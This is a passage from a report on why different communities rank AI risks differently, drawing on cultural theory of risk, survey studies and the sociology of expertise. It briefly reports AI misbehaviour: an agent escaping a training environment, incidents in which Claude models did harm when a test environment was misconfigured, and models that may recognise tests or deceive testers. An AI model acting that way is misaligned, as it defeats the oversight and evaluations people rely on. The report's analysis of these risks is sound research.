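People who expect the problem to be harder were less impressed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sets out its position. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible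 and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the group would want the US to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

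OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Perplexity gives companies a common measure, but further training after a model has learned to predict text can make it far better at carrying out tasks without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that rules have to be shared because caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. It had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

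### Sudden takeover and gradual collapse

Most of these proposals address the risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken social, political and economic systems until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption could reinforce each other in this way, even if no AI tried to seize power.

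If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that AI ethics researchers document also contribute to existential risk, and the two communities disagree less about danger than they seem to. But the theory has to explain why this damage would build up faster than people could repair it, and why societies could not recover from it as they have from wars, epidemics and financial crashes. Researchers can measure gradual change as it happens, for example by checking whether elections or electricity networks are becoming easier to disrupt.

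Companies' risk reports have so far focused more on sudden catastrophe than on gradual harm. The threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 report cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not the slow erosion of public trust or political institutions. A single company would also find that kind of damage hard to assess, because separate impact assessments miss cumulative effects.

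### AI as a normal technology

The main rival forecast, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that AI's economic and social effects will unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganize around it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws can change.

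Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument that greater intelligence gives an AI system power. They argue that a system that outperforms people on tests has only the access and authority people give it, and that people can restrict both through monitoring, limited permissions, automatic shutoffs and similar methods. They regard catastrophic misalignment as far more speculative than accidents or misuse. They prefer policies that build resilience, meaning defenses that limit damage whatever its source. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

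Evidence from 2026 weakens part of this forecast. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives less protection if AI companies can quickly adopt their own products to build better AI. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure also appears among the criticisms Mowshowitz reports. Leading a task under human supervision is still well short of automating research, and faster research does not by itself give AI control over anything.

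Both sides can find support in the Claude incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would have called for checking that a test environment had no internet connection, an ordinary precaution that would have prevented the four incidents caused by the misconfiguration. People who fear a loss of control can reply that the models did harm when an ordinary precaution failed, and that more capable models will find more failures to exploit. If monitoring and restricted access keep working as models improve, that would strengthen the case for treating AI like other dangerous technologies.

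### Should AI safety cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety that does not depend on which forecast is right. Many safety researchers already endorse this definition in principle but use a narrower one when deciding what counts as safety work.

OpenAI's November proposal is a recent example of "AI safety" used in the narrower sense. The company presents it as a starting point for shared AI safety standards, but the standards concern human control over superintelligence. A hiring model that rejected every Black applicant could meet them. That gap would matter little if other rules covered discrimination, but it could matter if governments treated the people who write such standards as the experts on AI safety in general.

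Adopting a shared definition would not make people agree on priorities. Someone who counts 100 billion future people could accept everything Harding and Kirk-Giannini say and still spend nearly the whole budget on preventing extinction. But under that definition, they would have to defend the choice by comparing it with work on bias or privacy, rather than ruling that work out as a different subject.

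## How well the cultural theory of risk explains the split

Someone who gives weight to future generations may rank AI's dangers differently from someone who puts the worst-off first. The cultural theory of risk offers a reason why whole communities settle on one priority or the other. It holds that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that support their form of social organization.

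The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to modern technology in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They began with the problem that nobody can know every danger, so people have to guard against some and ignore others. Douglas recalls in *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory* that Wildavsky could not understand why Americans had turned so angrily against nuclear power, which they had trusted two decades earlier. Douglas had a theory about how beliefs sustain different kinds of society, developed partly from studies of witchcraft and ancestor cults in Africa.

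### Group and grid

Douglas classifies societies on two scales. "Group" measures how strongly a community binds its members and controls their lives. It is low for someone who attends a church once a year and high for a nun in a convent. "Grid" measures how far rules and assigned roles constrain people. In a high-grid family, the youngest child goes to bed first by rule, while in a low-grid family each child negotiates a bedtime.

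Combining high and low values gives four ways of life. The views of nature in the table come from Adams (2016), a handbook chapter also titled *Risk and Culture*. The rest draws on Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* and on work by Douglas and Adams.

| Way of life | Group | Grid | View of nature | Dangers it stresses | Whom it blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
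| Hierarchy | Strong | High | Manageable within limits | Crime, terrorism, disorder | People who break the rules |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | Fragile | Pollution, nuclear power | Big business and other elites |
| Individualism | Weak | Low | Robust | Limits on trade and freedom | Regulators |
| Fatalism | Weak | High | Unpredictable | None in particular | Bad luck |

*Risk and Culture* mainly described a conflict between people who fear technology and people who accept its risks. Wildavsky and others later developed the fuller scheme. Douglas came to call egalitarian communities, such as religious sects, "enclaves" because they withdraw from a society whose inequalities they reject.

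### How naming a danger defends a social order

A community has to persuade its members to follow its rules, and it is easier to forbid something that harms innocent people. Suppose the members of a commune believe that the pursuit of profit corrupts people. Their case against a nearby chemical company becomes much stronger if its waste is also poisoning the river, so they have a reason to look for evidence of poisoning and to believe what they find. People who admire the company have a reason to doubt the same evidence, because accepting it would justify restrictions on a business they value. Kahan quotes Douglas and Wildavsky's conclusion that disputes over risk are part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

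The cultural theory of risk is about why people notice one danger and overlook another, so it cannot show whose fears are correct. Waste that people fear for cultural reasons may still be poisonous. Adams gives asbestos and smoking as examples of real dangers that medical statisticians exposed despite resistance from the industries that profited from them.

Douglas originally thought that enclaves had a special need for outside enemies. Enclaves have no ranks for settling disputes, and they can punish disloyal members only by expelling them, which shrinks the group. Leaders hold the group together by declaring outsiders evil, and members come to see the world as divided between good and evil.

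### Placing the four AI communities

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote before any of the four communities worked on AI. The assignments that follow are this report's own, except where a source is named.

Impact assessors are the easiest to place. Adams puts risk assessors and compliance officers among the hierarchists, along with the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. In a 2002 report, Adams and Michael Thompson predicted that egalitarians would accuse this regulator of doing too little and individualists would accuse it of doing too much. Adams thinks the prediction has held up. Canada's tool for assessing algorithms, with its four impact levels and a named official in charge, also looks hierarchical. But citizens can challenge environmental assessments in court, and under the theory hierarchists have little reason to welcome such challenges to authority.

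Public health fits both the hierarchist and egalitarian categories. Its agencies collect official data and advise governments on rules, which is the hierarchist's approach. Researchers who study AI companies as they would tobacco companies blame big business, as egalitarians do, and the profession's concern with unequal health also suggests an egalitarian view.

AI ethics researchers look egalitarian because they trace harm to powerful companies and put disadvantaged groups first. If the theory is right, they should readily believe that a rich industry is endangering everyone, yet many of them reject claims that AI could cause human extinction. A defender of the theory could reply that they reject these claims because talk of extinction makes the companies sound powerful. That may be true, but the theory could have explained their accepting the claims equally well, so this case does little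 to test it.

The existential risk community resembles an enclave. It began as a small group warning of doom, and its research and social life still reinforce each other. Some members want developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it, which is close to Adams's egalitarian rule to assume something is dangerous if you cannot prove it safe. But in the theory an enclave should reject commerce, and many people in this community favor technology and markets. Some, like Amodei, work for the companies whose products they fear. Members also propose speed limits and international agreements, which would suit a hierarchist better.

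Douglas later revised the theory in a way that could let the existential risk community count as an enclave, but the revised theory no longer explains why this community worries about AI in particular. Studies of small, closed fundamentalist communities in Israel found that they were on good terms with mainstream society, which subsidized their education and exempted them from military service. Douglas concluded that enclaves varied much more than the theory had assumed, and the existential risk community could be one of the friendlier kind. But the theory had linked enclaves to fear of technology through their hostility to commerce, which a friendlier enclave would lack.

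None of the four communities is clearly individualist or fatalist. People who want AI to advance faster would be the obvious individualists. Fatalists might include people whose benefits or job applications depend on software they cannot influence. Douglas observes that nobody asks such people for their opinion, which may be why they have no professional community.

### Dake's scales and Sjöberg's test

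Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky, turned the theory into a questionnaire around 1990. Using two surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents, Dake built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. People scored as individualists if they agreed, for example, that the welfare state tends to destroy initiative. Dake reported that the scales correlated with people's concerns about society, but left out correlations that were not statistically significant.

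Researchers usually judge a scale by the share of variance it explains, which is how much of the difference between people's answers it accounts for. For a single scale, this share is the square of its correlation with those answers, so a scale with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance.

Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's three original scales to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. They also rated 36 concerns about society, such as crime and inflation, and 51 technological and environmental risks. Sjöberg measured their political attitudes, trust in officials, dissatisfaction with everyday life and general sensitivity, the average rating a person gives to all the other items on a list. The table gives the average variance explained.

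| What Sjöberg used to predict the ratings | Social concerns | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dake's three scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, dissatisfaction and sensitivity | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| The same three plus Dake's scales | 39.5% | 48.7% |

After Sjöberg accounted for people's general sensitivity to risk, Dake's scales added less than one percentage point to the prediction of risk ratings. The concerns they predicted best included poverty, racial injustice and civil liberties, and none were technological. Sjöberg concluded that the theory most likely "simply is wrong".

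That verdict is stronger than the data support. The sample was small, and 79% of it had finished college. General sensitivity is also a poor alternative explanation. People who rate 50 risks highly will probably rate the next one highly too, but general sensitivity doesn't explain why. Even so, the scales did badly at the task Dake designed them for. Sjöberg calculated that more reliable scales would have raised the variance explained in earlier, mostly European studies only from about 5% to 7%.

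*Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998) reported similarly weak results from a larger survey. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris analyzed interviews with 1,022 French adults about 20 risks, and their version of Dake's questionnaire explained at most 6.3% of the variance in ratings of any one risk. As the theory predicts, egalitarians gave higher ratings to nuclear power, chemical waste and air pollution, and hierarchists to terrorism and city crime. But egalitarians also worried more about AIDS and smoking, which is harder to explain, and individualism had almost no relationship with ratings of any risk. Brenot and colleagues say they tested the questionnaire and not the theory, so the weak results do not necessarily count against Douglas.

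### Kahan's cultural cognition studies

The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects that Dake's method lets a person score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction about what that person will fear. Kahan and colleagues instead use two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, which together give each person a single position.

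Kahan and his colleagues used a representative sample of 1,800 US residents to examine why white men tend to rate environmental risks lower than other people do. The difference between racial groups disappeared once they accounted for how hierarchical and individualistic people's views were. The difference between men and women disappeared once they accounted for the extreme skepticism of white men with hierarchical views. Kahan argues that these men have the most to lose if people blame industry and government, because their status comes from holding authority in those institutions.

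An experiment with about 1,850 people is more relevant to a new technology. Kahan and colleagues chose nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Some participants received balanced information about its risks and benefits, and others received none. Without the information, an estimated 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The information raised that estimate to 86% among hierarchical individualists and lowered it to 23% among egalitarian communitarians.

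Kahan attributes this to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to adopt beliefs that keep a person in good standing with a valued group. A researcher whose colleagues all distrust AI companies would lose standing with them for defending one, and may become more critical of evidence in its favor without noticing.

These results are stronger than Dake's, but they don't resolve Sjöberg's question of how much of the variation in risk perception worldview explains. Kahan reports that worldview predicts views on several risks better than education, income, personality or political ideology does. Even the best of these predictors could leave most of the variation unexplained. The nanotechnology participants also knew very little about the subject, whereas AI professionals have spent years studying theirs. That may make the professionals harder to sway, or better at finding arguments for what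 they already believe.

### Studies of attitudes to AI

Two studies of US public opinion use the language of cultural theory or of shared cultures, but neither measures group and grid.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analyzed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 adults from August 2024. They sorted people by their answers to nine questions about AI, which covered concerns such as bias and job loss, trust in AI and views on regulation. They found four groups:

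- Extreme Alarm, 29.1%
- Concerned Pragmatists, 42.8%
- Moderate Skeptics, 17.5%
- AI Ambivalent, 10.6%, the least worried

They then compared the groups' views on driving in their communities. People in the Extreme Alarm group rated all six driving hazards, including speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other group did. Rafe and colleagues say that concern about driving rises steadily with concern about AI, and present this as evidence for cultural theory. The rise is not quite steady, since the AI Ambivalent group rated aggressive driving as slightly more serious than the Moderate Skeptics did, though this difference could be due to chance.

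The larger problem is that the survey had no questions about worldview. People who worry about everything would produce the same result, and Sjöberg had already found that such people account for much of the variation in risk ratings. But cultural theory predicts that people will fear some dangers and dismiss others. For example, an egalitarian should worry more about a technology company than about a drunk driver. If the people most alarmed about AI are also the most alarmed about drunk driving, general worry is the simpler explanation.

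*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) also found four groups in a representative US sample. One group worried about AI's negative effects but thought the technology was well regulated and trusted those overseeing it. The study calls these groups cultures because their members gave similar answers about AI. Cultures defined this way describe people's views on AI, but not the social organization that might have led to those views.

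### Circular reasoning and convenient labels

Critics such as the anthropologist Åsa Boholm have called the theory circular. With AI, if the only evidence that ethics researchers are egalitarian is that they blame companies, their egalitarianism cannot explain why they do so.

Dake's questionnaire has a similar problem. One statement on the egalitarianism scale is that racial injustice is a very serious problem, and racial injustice is also one of the 36 concerns the scale was supposed to predict. The misuse of scientific knowledge appears on both lists too. Some of the 9.3% in Sjöberg's results may therefore come from people answering nearly the same question twice.

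Kahan has a better defense against the charge of circularity. The experiment used scales with statements about matters such as family roles and government interference to predict reactions to a technology that most participants barely knew. That is not circular, although several of the statements criticize government regulation, which makes them close to opinions about whether to regulate a new technology.

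A related objection is that theorists can change the labels to suit the facts. Douglas and other theorists expect people with weak group and high grid to be fatalists who see no point in precautions. Kahan instead expects them to resemble a cowboy who resents outside interference but runs a ranch with strict roles, and who fears social deviance but dismisses climate change. Kahan defends the new label because it produces predictions that the research has confirmed. Still, the same category now covers two very different kinds of people, and anyone classifying an AI community could choose whichever fits.

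Douglas's remedy is to choose a particular time and place, then work out separate indicators of group and regulation. In an AI community, researchers could measure group by how many of a person's friends, housemates and employers belong to the community, and regulation by how far job titles determine who may speak on which subject. They would need to record both before looking at which risks the community fears.

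### From individuals to professions

Sjöberg, Kahan, and Brenot and colleagues all surveyed members of the public. Members of a profession share training, employers and clients, so a theory that explains little about how the public sees risk could explain more or less about how epidemiologists see it.

Cultural theory might explain more of the differences among professional groups than among ordinary citizens. Sjöberg cites research by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter on elite groups, from the military to liberal media leaders. Two measures of ideology explained more than 40% of the variance in how risky these groups considered nuclear power plants. Sjöberg suggests that such groups differ from each other more than ordinary citizens do, and that the risk questions may have been close to political questions. Both points could also apply to AI professionals who argue in public.

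Cultural theorists disagree about whether worldviews belong to people or to institutions. The review *Cultural Theory and Risk* describes an individual's views as the product of organizations, peer groups and other sources of authority. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who worked with Douglas, went further and suggested that people take on the outlook of their institution and drop it when they leave. On this view, an impact assessor who joined an AI safety non-profit would soon worry about different things. The theory would then describe an institutional difference, whereas it would describe a substantive difference in values if Kahan is right that people carry stable worldviews with them.

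Kahan proposed an experiment to settle the question. Researchers would move people between institutions at random, so that they could not choose ones that suited them, and see whether their fears changed. He doubted that their fears would change, and knew of nobody who had tried the experiment.

Historical work offers some support for applying the theory to professions. According to Douglas, David Bloor compared mathematics departments at three types of university in 19th-century Germany and found that their organization matched the topics they researched and the way they treated a famous anomaly. Bloor studied the departments themselves rather than combining members' questionnaire answers. But a historian who knows the outcome can find a match more easily than someone who has to predict it. Professions also have an interest in problems they can claim as their own, which could produce similar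 patterns without any shared worldview.

### Two predictions

If cultural theory explains the split over AI, the disagreement should come mainly from values. People may argue mostly about facts, as Kahan's participants would have done over nanotechnology, but their factual beliefs should follow their values, so new evidence should do little to bring the communities together. It would count against the theory if people with the same values were deeply divided over how capable AI will become, or if they changed their priorities when their forecasts changed. Surveys of experts and analyses of their arguments can help to check this by separating factual premises from value premises.

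Cultural theory also predicts that a person's views on AI will match their views on other risks. To test this, researchers have to remove each person's general tendency to worry. Suppose one person rates AI, nuclear power, chemical waste, crime and terrorism at 8 out of 10 each, and another rates them 8, 7, 7, 2 and 1. Both give AI an 8, but subtracting each person's average leaves the first with five zeros and the second with +3, +2, +2, −3 and −4. Only the second person's ratings fit the pattern the theory predicts for an egalitarian.

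The same test could show whether the existential risk community is an enclave. If it is, its members should be more suspicious than most people of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If they fear AI but welcome both technologies, their arguments about AI probably explain their fear better than a general worldview does.

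## How professions claim a problem as their own

A profession gains work, income and authority when other people accept that a problem belongs to it. Sociologists of expertise study how professions win that acceptance. Their theories could explain why communities see AI risk differently even if the members of each community share no particular worldview.

### Five accounts of expertise

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott uses "jurisdiction" to mean a profession's recognized claim to a class of problems. Professionals diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it, and rivals with a more convincing diagnosis or treatment can take it from them. Around 1900, American clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists all offered help with everyday personal troubles. In Abbott's account, the clergy's claim weakened partly because they had no theory of these troubles comparable to the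 medical theories.

The way a law defines safety can determine which profession gets jurisdiction over AI. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and other harms from ordinary use, and relied on independent audits. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. The blueprint's definition creates work for auditors, while the bill's creates work for people who test models for catastrophic abilities. Neither group gained much, because the blueprint was not binding and California's governor vetoed the bill. Wang adds that a vague word can also help communities work together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" for matters from civil rights to biological weapons,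 so people could support the order without agreeing on a definition.

Boundary-work is the effort to mark some people or methods as legitimate and others as outsiders. Gieryn (1983) argues in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that scientists do this to gain authority and careers, to deny both to "pseudoscientists", and to keep politicians out of their research. They draw the boundary differently for different rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical when comparing it with religion and as theoretical when comparing it with engineering. Both sides of the argument over AI do boundary-work. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collects the terms critics use for worries about advanced AI, including "pseudoscientific" and "crypto-religious", then calls people who reject every concern about AI "deniers", like those who deny climate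 change.

Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares how particle physicists and molecular biologists produce knowledge. The physicists worked in teams of hundreds and spent much of their time measuring the errors of their detector. The biologists worked at small benches, and when an experiment failed, they usually changed the procedure and tried again. AI researchers also differ in what they doubt. If a model passes a test, an alignment researcher may suspect that it recognized that it was being tested. An auditor of face recognition is more likely to ask whether the test photographs included enough darker-skinned women.

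In a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses, Gil Eyal separates experts from expertise, which he defines as a network of people, tools, concepts and institutions that together can get a task done. Few parents of autistic children had credentials, but they belonged to such a network, along with therapists and diagnostic checklists. METR's staff likewise need Anthropic's records to assess its models, and however skilled they are, they can do less when Anthropic withholds records.

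In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans think this kind of analysis goes too far if it makes everyone an expert. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with those who do. Neither requires credentials. For example, after the Chernobyl disaster, sheep farmers in northern England knew things about grazing that government scientists needed to know but didn't. A policy researcher who can question engineers closely about a model, but could not train one, has interactional expertise in AI.

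### What these accounts predict

If Abbott is right, professionals who describe a problem in a way their methods cannot address make it easier for a rival profession to take it over, so we should expect each community to describe AI risk in terms its own methods can handle. Knorr Cetina's work suggests that members will also find other communities' evidence less convincing than their own, and Eyal's work suggests that their claims will depend on the data and tools they can get.

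Much of what the four communities write fits the prediction. Epidemiologists call AI an exposure, assessors score its impacts, AI ethics researchers find unequal error rates, and alignment researchers look for faulty goals. The WHO's preference for specific medical uses of AI, where it has authority, also fits.

The same pattern would appear if people first decided what was dangerous and then learned the methods to study it. Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment helps here because the students did not choose their forms, and some of their new worries still matched the form they received. Abbott's account also explains some cases poorly. Doctors who warn about AGI have claimed a problem that medicine cannot treat. AI ethics researchers who want to ban face recognition would put its auditors out of work, and safety researchers who call for a long pause would leave themselves fewer new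 models to study. Some people evidently put their view of the danger ahead of their profession's interests.

### Inside the existential risk community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton used the idea of an epistemic culture to study the existential risk community, which they call the AI safety epistemic community. They traced four mechanisms by which it forms and sustains itself. On the *Overthink* podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the researchers began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was later disgraced.

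The first mechanism is online community-building, through forums and career advice. The website 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs at AI companies and in government that its staff think could reduce existential risk. Newcomers also tend to read the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The second is forecasting. Giving a distant possibility a date or a probability can make it feel urgent. The third is research papers, which members often post on forums without peer review and others quickly build on.

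Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that a funder chooses. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI's dangers. Such a contest rewards dissent, but only on the funder's question. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities merge moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that members carry both into companies, universities and policy organizations. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, also describes a related project that examined the daily work of alignment researchers. Ahmed found most interviewees earnest. Not all were effective altruists, and many seemed to want somewhere to discuss their fears without stigma.

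The study's researchers started with the grants of a donor committed to effective altruism, so they were likely to find many ties to effective altruism. They left out other communities, so the study cannot show whether AI ethics researchers rely any less on friends, shared reading and sympathetic funders. It also cannot show whether forums change people's minds or attract people who already agree. Ahmed openly criticizes the community and calls its fears speculative, a description that was easier to defend before the Claude incidents of 2026 gave researchers real misbehavior to study.

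Many insiders agree with much of this account but disagree about whether it describes a fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, is more critical. In 2023, he listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The forum post *now what why field builders need more skin in the game* mocks a "pyramid scheme" argument for recruitment, and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the research.

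### Similar priorities, different methods

Bo and colleagues provide a better test of the prediction because they asked people from several disciplines the same questions. The 93 researchers they surveyed included 32 in technical fields and 26 in sociotechnical ones. Everyone rated four risks, including biased decisions, the erosion of human skills and human extinction, and then rated how useful various methods would be for studying each one. Some methods involved human subjects, such as trying out a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

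The disciplines largely agreed on how serious the risks were but differed more over methods. The table shows how much more useful researchers found methods with human subjects than the alternatives, estimated by adding up the coefficients of Bo and colleagues' statistical model. A negative number means they preferred the alternatives.

| Type of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
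|---|---|---|
| Serious and current, such as biased decisions | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Serious and future, such as extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Less serious and current, such as skill erosion | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Less serious and future | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers were less enthusiastic about studies with human subjects, as the theory predicts, but they still preferred them for the most pressing risks. People in this sample probably agree more about how serious the risks are than people elsewhere do, because those who attend a conference on both safety and ethics have already shown an interest in each other's work.

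In every discipline, researchers did fewer studies with human subjects than they thought would be useful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding, at 2.3. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon an experiment that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Institutional constraints such as funding may therefore lead a field to rely on benchmarks even when its members think other methods are better.

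### Money, careers and places to publish

Funding figures for the two AI communities are hard to compare. Coefficient Giving's $205 million is only one donor's spending, and Ahmed also mentions a $20 million pool of National Science Foundation grants that the community helped to create. AI ethics seems to have no equivalent total. The nearest recent figure is from October 2025, when ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, pledged to spend $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. The money will also fund work on education, culture and labor, so only part of it will reach AI ethics researchers.

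One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said safety groups have "money and presence". *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* lists this imbalance among the ethics camp's main grievances, but adds that some in the safety camp deny it exists. How funders word their grants matters as well as how much they give. Bo and colleagues point to OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which mainly sought technical work. They argue that this discourages people from proposing other kinds of work.

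Career incentives can push in the same direction. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. A computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Both draw young researchers toward alignment and the companies that employ people to do it. Supervisors also have influence. One student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser cared only about benchmarks and achieving AGI, so the student was fitting the social questions they considered important into what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate. Most people in the survey reported little harm to their careers from doing human research (the average rating was 0.9 out of 4), so pressure like this may be severe for a few people but not typical. AI ethics researchers complain instead that companies have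 fired some of them for raising concerns.

The communities also developed around different venues. When Andrus and colleagues wrote in 2021, AI safety had only workshops at larger AI meetings, while AI ethics had its own conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety researchers came to rely on forums, some of which restrict membership. To join the AI Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first win the trust of existing members, usually by posting on LessWrong. Bo and colleagues recruited interviewees at a newer conference, where one felt that the attempt to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year". Co-authorship data point to a similar divide.

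Critics of the industry choose sympathetic venues too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviews Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue of the journal First Monday. Burrell and Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in their issue, whose readers were likely to welcome it, just as LessWrong's readers are likely to welcome a forecast of early AGI.

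### A proposed code for safety research

If the same people fund, write and read research, an error can last a long time. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles to prevent this, partly in response to Ahmed and colleagues. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, list what they do not know, and have at least one independent team try to break any major safety result. They could withhold dangerous details, but a committee with named members would have to publish the reasons. Organizers would choose by lottery which important claims outsiders check, so that a laboratory could not protect its strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

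The evidence that the field needs such a code is thin so far. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified them alone. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. In the audit's table, independent verification averaged about 0.6 and scored zero only for papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation, although Navaie writes that it scored near zero in every group of papers. Uncertainty accounting scored zero throughout.

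Navaie recognizes that a laboratory that was alone in adopting the code would take on the burden while its competitors moved faster. The paper therefore suggests that conferences make the rules a condition of acceptance, and that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. This would change incentives without requiring anyone to change their mind about AI. If the communities' views then converged, that would show their disagreement had been partly institutional.

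### Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Journalists and legislators often ask people who build AI whether it is dangerous. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, considers most of them the wrong experts. Someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits, and a software developer may not be a security specialist. In 2009, a panel of AI researchers was skeptical that machines might rapidly improve themselves or escape human control. Yampolskiy thinks their skill in computer vision or pattern recognition did not qualify them to judge.

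The analogy shows that the two skills differ, but not who has the second one. Fire engineers learn where to put exits from real fires and evacuations. Nobody has watched people lose or keep control of a superintelligent system, so by Collins and Evans's standard nobody has contributory expertise in the whole problem. But some people have it in parts of the problem. Model testers know how current systems deceive them, security engineers know how intruders get in, and epidemiologists know how a pathogen spreads. The builders' knowledge is also more relevant than Yampolskiy suggests, because the risk depends partly on what the technology will be able to do.

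Yampolskiy also discounts commentators who have not read the main books on AI risk. That is reasonable when they attack arguments that nobody makes. Surveys can measure how common this unfamiliarity is, and one has asked AI experts whether they know the safety field's basic concepts. But if critics have to master a community's reading list before anyone will listen, the community effectively chooses its own critics.

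AI ethics researchers would add people whom AI has harmed. Bo and colleagues recommend that expert panels and parliamentary hearings treat experience of harm as a kind of evidence that technical research will not reveal. Like the sheep farmers, a benefit claimant whom software wrongly flagged may know things that the developer does not, such as how long an appeal takes and which bills go unpaid in the meantime. This knowledge helps in judging that system, but not in forecasting superintelligence. Someone with expertise on one AI risk may know little about another, so a government that appoints a single panel on "AI risk" will probably give some members authority over questions outside their expertise.

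### Explaining a belief does not refute it

All five accounts face the objection that explaining why a group holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. Assuming that it does is the genetic fallacy, which people commit against every side in this dispute. Ahmed's research attributes fear of extinction to the influence of forums and donors, and a reader may wrongly take that as a refutation. Yampolskiy attributes skepticism partly to the salaries and stock options of people in the AI industry. Even if both explanations are correct, they do not establish how dangerous AI is.

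How experts came to hold a belief affects how much an outsider should learn from their agreement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true, then hears that a community of experts agrees on it. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that they would agree.

- In an open community, there is a 30% chance that they would agree even if the claim were false. The reader should raise the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%.
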